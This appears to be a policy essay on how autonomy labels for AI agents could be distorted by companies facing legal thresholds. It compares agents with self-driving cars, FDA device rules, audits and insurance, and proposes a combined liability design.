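No American state or EU country appears to require a licence for general-purpose agents based on their autonomy level, so sellers lack one of the main reasons carmakers have to claim a low level. Sellers may never have to state a level to a regulator.

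Many of the losses AI agents cause will be financial, and the parties will often have a contract. If an agent orders 10,000 of the wrong part, the customer and the software company can argue over a refund without anyone deciding who was in control. Large customers can bargain in advance. A bank that buys agents for thousands of employees can demand test results and activity logs, and negotiate who pays for which mistakes. Its lawyers will care more about the list of actions an agent is permitted to take than about its autonomy level.

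Those negotiations don't protect people who took no part in them, such as the applicants whom Workday's software may have screened. Unlike the applicants, the more than 11,500 organisations that use the software could all read their contracts before signing.

Other differences between agents and cars make an agent's label easier to distort. A user can change how often an agent asks for approval, so a label that was accurate at the time of sale may soon be wrong. California requires autonomous cars to carry a crash recorder, but no general rule requires companies to preserve an agent's settings after it does harm, even though the company may hold the only useful record.

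An agent can also involve several firms. One trains the model, another builds the product around it, a third connects it to a payment system, and the customer chooses the permissions. Each can truthfully describe its own part as limited. Workday told the court that two different companies had built the three disputed features and that each employer decided whether to switch them on. The Directive gives European victims some protection by letting them claim the full amount from any of several liable firms. In an American discrimination case, much of the argument may be about which firm made the decision.

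Outsiders also have a harder time seeing whether a person is supervising an AI agent than a robotaxi. Passengers in Tesla's first robotaxis could see whether a safety monitor was sitting in the front. Someone who receives an email from an agent can't tell whether its owner read the draft, approved it without reading it, or never saw it.

### The case that agents will not repeat the pattern

A sceptic could say that Tesla's conduct depended on unusual rules. Tesla had a strict permit system to avoid and a standard that let it choose its own level, while most sellers of agents have neither. Under AB 316 and European product law, these sellers gain little by calling an agent less autonomous. They also have a commercial reason to accept more responsibility, because businesses will pay much more for an agent that finishes work unattended than for one that an employee must watch. Robotaxi companies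 in Texas filed at Level 4 when they had to do so to collect driverless fares, and agent companies might do the same.

This argument is strong for products such as coding agents, where the buyer is usually a business and few laws depend on who makes each decision. It also fits with OpenAI openly advertising the limits of Presence, its agents for businesses. The pattern seen in cars may not hold for such products.

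The comparison with robotaxis is less convincing, because a company can charge for an agent without making such a filing. It can advertise unattended work while its contract requires the user to monitor everything. Customers can still leave the agent unattended, as the programmer did over lunch. The seller gets the revenue from high autonomy without accepting the responsibility that a robotaxi company takes on in Texas.

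The label can still matter in court under a rule without a step. AB 316 leaves comparative fault in place, so a company can blame a user who had a duty to monitor the system and didn't. This is a weaker incentive than a permit system, because it applies only after something has gone wrong and only if the victim sues. But a company can easily add a sentence to its terms requiring users to monitor the system, so even a weak incentive may be enough.

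Researchers could test the prediction by comparing products from the same company, such as an agent that writes code and one that screens job applicants. If legal thresholds distort labels, the company's advertisements and formal descriptions should differ more on the hiring agent's autonomy than on the coding agent's. That gap should also widen in Europe after December 2027, when the high-risk duties are due to start. If the gap is equally wide for both agents, ordinary sales exaggeration and standard legal caution would explain it better.

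## Ways to design an autonomy scale that resists distortion

An autonomy scale resists distortion if a company is best off claiming the level of autonomy its system has in use, even when the manual or default settings suggest a different one. Otherwise, the company has a reason to overstate the level, as Tesla did to buyers, or understate it, as a seller of hiring software might to a regulator.

### Let the boldest claim set the duties

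Lawmakers could regulate each product according to the highest level of autonomy its maker has claimed to anyone, which would remove the advantage of describing one product in two ways. Tesla told buyers it had designed its system to need no action from the person in the driver's seat. Under this rule, Tesla would have needed California's permit for autonomous vehicles, regardless of what its lawyers told the DMV.

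American law treats medical products similarly. A product counts as a medical device, and may need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if the company intends people to use it for diagnosis or treatment. Under the federal rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), the test is "objective intent", which officials can infer from the product's labels, advertising, design and distribution, and from anything the company's representatives say or write. A chief executive's post could therefore count, whereas it is uncertain whether it would under California's naming law. A distributor that intends a new use for the product must also supply suitable labelling. A similar rule for agents would cover a company that resold a general office agent for recruiting.

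The FDA applied the rule in 2025 to Whoop, a maker of fitness wristbands. One feature gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure, which Whoop said was for wellness and not diagnosis. The agency disagreed in a warning letter, FDA's *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025). It quoted the company's website, which promised "medical-grade health & performance insights", and pointed to a gauge that coloured readings green, yellow or orange. In the FDA's view, Whoop's disclaimers could not outweigh that design, and some people were already using the feature to monitor high blood pressure. By the same reasoning, a contract telling users to monitor an agent constantly would count for little if the company had designed the agent to run overnight.

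Enforcement is the main weakness. Whoop kept the feature on sale, and in January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on wellness products. By June the FDA had closed the case, after Whoop changed the feature and its labelling, according to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*.

The rule took longer to work in an earlier case. Owlet sold a sock that tracked a baby's heart rate and oxygen level. FDA had been telling the company since 2016 that the sock was a medical device, but Owlet kept selling it for five years. FDA's letter *Owlet Baby Care, Inc. MARCS-CMS 616354* (2021) quoted listings on Amazon, Walmart and Target as evidence. Kindelan (2021) reported that Owlet withdrew the sock within two months of the letter, and Owlet says it obtained two FDA clearances in 2023.

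Agents would be harder to judge, because officials could not infer an autonomy level from a claim like "built to handle everything". They would have to decide what a reasonable buyer would leave the agent to do alone after seeing the advertisement. Koopman made a similar argument about cars in 2022. He wrote that if a carmaker advertises a feature by showing drivers clapping their hands, the carmaker should have data showing that a driver who is clapping can recover from the system's worst error, and should not be able to blame the driver for clapping.

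### Remove the jump in liability

A boldest-claim rule would keep the jump in liability between Levels 2 and 3. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Koopman would remove most of it. *Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver". An injured person could then bring an ordinary negligence claim against the manufacturer if the automation drove in a way that would be negligent in a human. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) would compare the automation with an attentive, unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances.

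In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, Koopman (2023) defined a computer driver for Congress as any computer with sustained control of the steering, from Level 2 to Level 5. Under this approach, if a car ran a red light with its automation engaged, the victim would need to show only that a careful person would have stopped, not that the software was defective. Filing at Level 2 would not exempt the maker.

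Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, use four modes of operation to decide who is responsible:

| Mode | The human's job | Who has the duty of care |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Steers the car | The human |
| Supervisory | Watches the automation, or stands by to take over | The computer or the human, depending on the moment |
| Autonomous | None | The computer, with the manufacturer answering for it |
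| Testing | A trained test driver watches | The manufacturer |

Supervisory mode combines Levels 2 and 3. On the Center for Auto Safety podcast *Part 2 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*, Koopman called the line between those levels arbitrary from a consumer's or regulator's point of view.

AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone* assigns the duty of care in supervisory mode to the computer while it steers. If the computer requests a handover or the human ignores warnings to pay attention, the duty passes to the human after a ten-second grace period. Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, adds that people must intervene when they could reasonably be expected to know they should. Under this requirement, a driver who sees a child in the road can't wait for the grace period to end.

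In the Key Largo crash, Autopilot disengaged 1.65 seconds before impact, so under this rule its last alert would not have passed the duty to George McGee in time. But a jury could still have blamed him for failing to step in, because he was pressing the accelerator and reaching for his phone.

Ten seconds may be too short. Koopman has written that people who have stopped paying attention can take tens of seconds to understand what is happening around them. In a JURIST commentary, he and Widen also raise the case of a car that hands over control when the driver can no longer avoid a crash.

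No state appears to have adopted the computer driver. The closest working precedent is the rule that employers pay for harm their employees negligently cause at work. A delivery company generally owes as much for a crash by a closely supervised trainee as for one by a veteran, so it gains little by exaggerating the supervision. But companies usually don't have to pay for the negligence of independent contractors, and some mislabel their workers as contractors partly for that reason. Courts respond by looking at how much control the company actually has over the workers.

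The computer driver would also have a boundary, between conventional and supervisory modes, but a carmaker would have to stop the car from steering itself to cross it, not just rewrite the manual. *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* proposes another boundary that outsiders can observe. Regulators would treat a feature as they would a Level 3 system if it could turn at junctions or take motorway exits. Tesla's City Streets would have crossed that boundary in 2020, whatever Tesla intended for the final version.

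### The profit model under the new rules

The earlier profit model can show how these two ideas would change a company's choice. As before, a bold name brings in 40, crashes cost 60, permits and reports at Level 3 cost 15, and a bold name filed at Level 2 carries an expected penalty of 10.

The jump in liability would disappear if the company paid half of crash costs at either level, instead of 20 percent at Level 2 and 90 percent at Level 3. Under the boldest-claim rule, using the bold name could trigger every Level 3 duty, including the Level 3 share of crash costs, instead of the penalty.

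| Name and filed level | Original rules | Half of crash costs at either level | Bold name triggers Level 3 duties | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold, Level 2 | **18** | **0** | −29 | **−5** |
| Bold, Level 3 | −29 | −5 | −29 | **−5** |
| Plain, Level 2 | −12 | −30 | **−12** | −30 |
| Plain, Level 3 | −69 | −45 | −69 | −45 |

With an equal share of crash costs, a company with a bold name loses only 5 by moving its filing up to Level 3, compared with 47 before. The 5 is the permit and reporting costs minus the expected penalty, and it is the same at any equal share. If the chance of a penalty of 100 rose from 10 percent to above 15 percent, the company would keep the bold name and file at Level 3. Under the original figures, no penalty could produce that result, because the company would switch to a plain name first. But the equal share doesn't discourage the bold name, which still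 earns 30 more than the plain one.

If the bold name triggers Level 3 duties and the original shares stay, the company does better with the plain name, at −12 against −29 for the bold one. That is the right result for a system that needs supervision, but if the system can drive itself, the rule leads the company to understate the system's autonomy.

With both changes, the company keeps the bold name and accepts the duties, because that leaves it at −5 rather than −30. It would make the same choice even if the system couldn't do what the name implied, since the figures don't depend on capability. In practice, a poor system would crash more, and the company would drop the name once crash costs under it passed 110. Crashes are a terrible way to find out that a system doesn't work, so somebody has to check its capability first.

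The rules also fail to correct a company that is content with a plain name, because it saves at least 15 in every column by filing a capable system at Level 2.

### Measure autonomy in use

A regulator could catch that kind of underclaim by looking at how customers use the product. An agent's logs can record each action, whether anyone approved it, and how long the agent ran before a person stepped in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed public example, covering the company's own coding agent, Claude Code, and a sample of nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers built on its models.

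By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was above 40 percent. An autonomy level based on the default setting would therefore be wrong for a large share of experienced users' sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for beginners. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that they had stopped approving every step and instead watched for trouble. They may also have been attempting harder tasks. Either way, a regulator who counted only approvals would underestimate how much these users supervised the agent.

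Running times are just as easy to misread, because a seller could truthfully quote the median to a regulator and the 99.9th percentile to a customer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

The result also depends on whether the scale counts sessions or actions. If an agent takes 10 actions in each of 60 sessions where the user approves everything, and 100 in each of 40 sessions where it runs unattended, the unattended sessions account for 40 percent of sessions but 87 percent of actions. A regulator would have to choose the measure, because otherwise each company would choose the one that suited it.

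Anthropic knew much less about agents that its customers had built, because it could see single actions but couldn't reliably group them into sessions. It also couldn't tell whether a person had reviewed the work later. Claude, which Anthropic used to classify the actions, judged that a human was involved in 73 percent of them. That figure is probably too high, since manual checks showed that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Involvement fell as tasks got harder, from 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on complex ones, so a single average for a product can hide its riskiest use.

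Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. A scale could count those separately, since a person can't correct them afterwards.

Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people, covering October 2025 to April 2026. Use can therefore be measured on a large scale, but Anthropic did this voluntarily and on its own product. The best precedent for compulsory records is the tachograph, which logs driving and rest times in European lorries so that police can check them at the roadside. The main weakness of this design is tampering. Some drivers have used magnets to make a moving lorry look parked.

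### Have an outsider assign the level

An independent body could check the logs, or test the product before sale, as Feng and colleagues propose with their autonomy certificates. European regulators already approve cars before companies may sell them. When the Dutch regulator approved Tesla's supervised system, it said publicly that the system was not self-driving, so Tesla's description of its product was no longer the only official one.

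An assessor may test something different from what customers use. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. European regulators had approved those cars. An agent developer could create a similar mismatch without fraud by submitting an agent that asks for approval and selling it to people who turn off the approval requests.

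Assessors also have an incentive to give favorable ratings if the companies they assess pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could switch to a more generous agency. A company seeking an autonomy certificate could similarly choose the assessor most likely to give it the rating it wants.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them from a common fund, and recheck some of their readings. In results published in 2013, these auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Randomly assigning assessors to AI agents would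 be harder at first, because few organisations know how to assess them.

### Make the company back its claim

A company can show that it believes its own claim by agreeing to pay when the claim turns out to be wrong, because this promise costs more for a worse product. Suppose two companies each sell an agent that makes 1,000 purchases a year for a customer without asking, and each mistake costs $200. The first company's agent makes a mistake once in 10,000 purchases, and the second's once in 100. Covering every mistake would cost the first company $20 a year per customer on average, and the second $2,000. If customers will pay an extra $300 a year for this guarantee, only the first company can afford to offer it.

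Autonomous medical diagnosis is a working example. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, which checks retinal photographs for an eye disease caused by diabetes. Staff at a family doctor's office can use it without an eye specialist reading the images. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has said since 2019 that developers of autonomous diagnostic systems should do both.

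Accepting liability made commercial sense for Digital Diagnostics. A family doctor might not buy a test that could lead to a lawsuit over images the doctor wasn't trained to read. The company could also estimate its risk, because the product answers one question about one disease. In a trial of 900 patients, it detected about 87 percent of cases and cleared about 90 percent of people without the disease. Nobody has comparable figures for an agent that handles whatever its owner asks. The FDA reviewed the evidence before the product went on sale, so the case doesn't show that accepting liability would be enough by itself.

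A small developer can't credibly promise to cover large losses, but an insurer can. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI that performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines a standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has good reason to find out how much the agent does alone and set its premiums accordingly.

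Insurers have little experience of such losses, though. A fault in a widely used model could also affect thousands of customers on the same day, whereas car crashes mostly happen independently. Some insurers would rather avoid the risk, and since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general business policies.

This design is most likely to fail because of exclusions and liability caps in the contract. Mercedes-Benz's promise to accept responsibility for Drive Pilot excluded careless drivers. An agent's insurance could similarly exclude any action the user should have monitored, which would restore the supervision clause. OpenAI's general terms could cap a $20-a-month subscriber's recovery at $240, and accepting so little liability would be very weak evidence of the company's confidence in its agent.

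### How companies could get round the rules

If duties depended on logs, a developer could raise its agent's approval rate by making the agent ask permission for trivial steps, such as opening a file. Counting only consequential actions would prevent this, but someone would have to define which actions are consequential. Cihon and colleagues had the same difficulty when they inspected code. They could not say whether an agent that asks only after trying several searches is more autonomous than one that asks after every mouse click, because that depends on what each agent asks about.

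Regulators would also need to know how much each system is used. In his testimony, Koopman asked for the hours and miles that each computer driver was active, so that outsiders could calculate failure rates. He also asked for tighter limits on what companies may redact. Agent developers could report how many actions of each kind their agents took and how many went wrong. A company could still falsify the figures, but this would be easier to detect if a third party held copies of the logs.

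Token approval is harder to deal with. A recruiter who clears 400 applications in ten minutes leaves a log full of human approvals. Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as a human or another AI, so on their scale the "approver" could even be another AI.

Airports have a similar problem with staff who watch X-ray screens for hours, so their software sometimes inserts a fake image of a weapon to check that they are looking. An agent could occasionally ask its user to approve a plainly wrong action that it would not carry out. If users approved most of these requests, the scale should treat the agent as acting alone. The tests would annoy people, and companies should not be allowed to use a failed test to blame the user for a later accident.

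Requiring approval for every action would probably lead people to approve more of them without proper review. Anthropic argues that such a rule would create friction without necessarily improving safety, and that the law should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells agents, but its data on interruptions provide some support.

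Small developers would find audits and insurance harder to afford than OpenAI or Meta would. A law could reduce the burden by basing duties on what an agent can do. An agent that only drafts text for its owner might need no audit, but any agent that spends money or deletes files would. Exempting small companies altogether would be a mistake, because a start-up's agent can empty a bank account as easily as a large company's can.

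The boldest-claim rule might also lead lawyers to remove every useful detail from product pages, leaving buyers with less information than they have now. The FDA's version partly prevents this, because the agency can rely on a product's design and circumstances of use even if the company says nothing. Lawmakers could go further by requiring a short factual description in a fixed format. An accurate description should add no duties beyond those that the agent's actual use would create.

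### A combined design for agents

The best design for agents would probably replace the single level with a statement of whether the agent acts alone or asks first for each kind of action, such as reading files, changing them, sending messages and spending money. The developer would write this statement, mark the actions that nobody can undo, and correct it using logs of actual use. If the developer advertised more independence than it stated, its duties would be based on what it advertised.

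Responsibility would depend on who had a real chance to prevent the harm:

| | What they would have to do | What they would answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Publish the statement, keep logs in a standard form, give access to an auditor it did not choose, and insure the consequential actions its agent takes alone | Mistakes a careful human assistant would have avoided, when the agent was acting alone |
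| Deployer (a business that uses the agent on customers or applicants) | Record the agent's purpose and settings, and give reviewers enough time and authority to reject its work | Harm from a use the developer had genuinely ruled out, or from reviews that were only a formality |
| User | Set limits, read the requests the agent sends, and respond to alerts within a reasonable time | Actions they approved with the relevant facts in front of them, and safeguards they turned off after a clear warning |

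Suppose a developer advertises that its agent works while the owner sleeps. At three in the morning, the agent uses a standing permission to buy a $900 non-refundable flight to Portland, Maine, though the owner's meeting is in Portland, Oregon. The developer would pay, because a careful assistant would have checked the calendar and nobody was awake to stop the purchase. A clause telling the owner to monitor purchases wouldn't change that, and in California, AB 316 would already prevent the developer from blaming the agent.

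The owner would bear the loss if the agent had waited until breakfast, clearly shown the destination, and received the owner's approval. If a travel company had supplied the agent to its customers and removed the confirmation screen, the company would pay.

If an agent buys tickets at night without asking the user, its developer would gain little by calling it an assistant, because auditors could see the purchases in the logs. Exaggerating the agent's independence would raise the developer's insurance premium and give the developer full responsibility for mistakes, which it might otherwise have shared with the user. The developer would still be tempted to make the agent ask for too many approvals, because each one moves some risk back to the user. Auditors would therefore have to treat excessive approval requests as a fault in the product.

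Large customers could write most of these terms into their own contracts. Consumers would need legislation, which would have to override contract clauses that require users to supervise an agent the company sold as needing no supervision.

It would also have to decide how much auditors may see. A personal agent's logs can contain its owner's emails, purchases and medical appointments. Anthropic protected its users' privacy by having Claude classify the records without letting staff read them. Auditors could also have a model classify the logs, but without reading them, they would find it harder to tell whether a person who clicked "approve" had understood the request.
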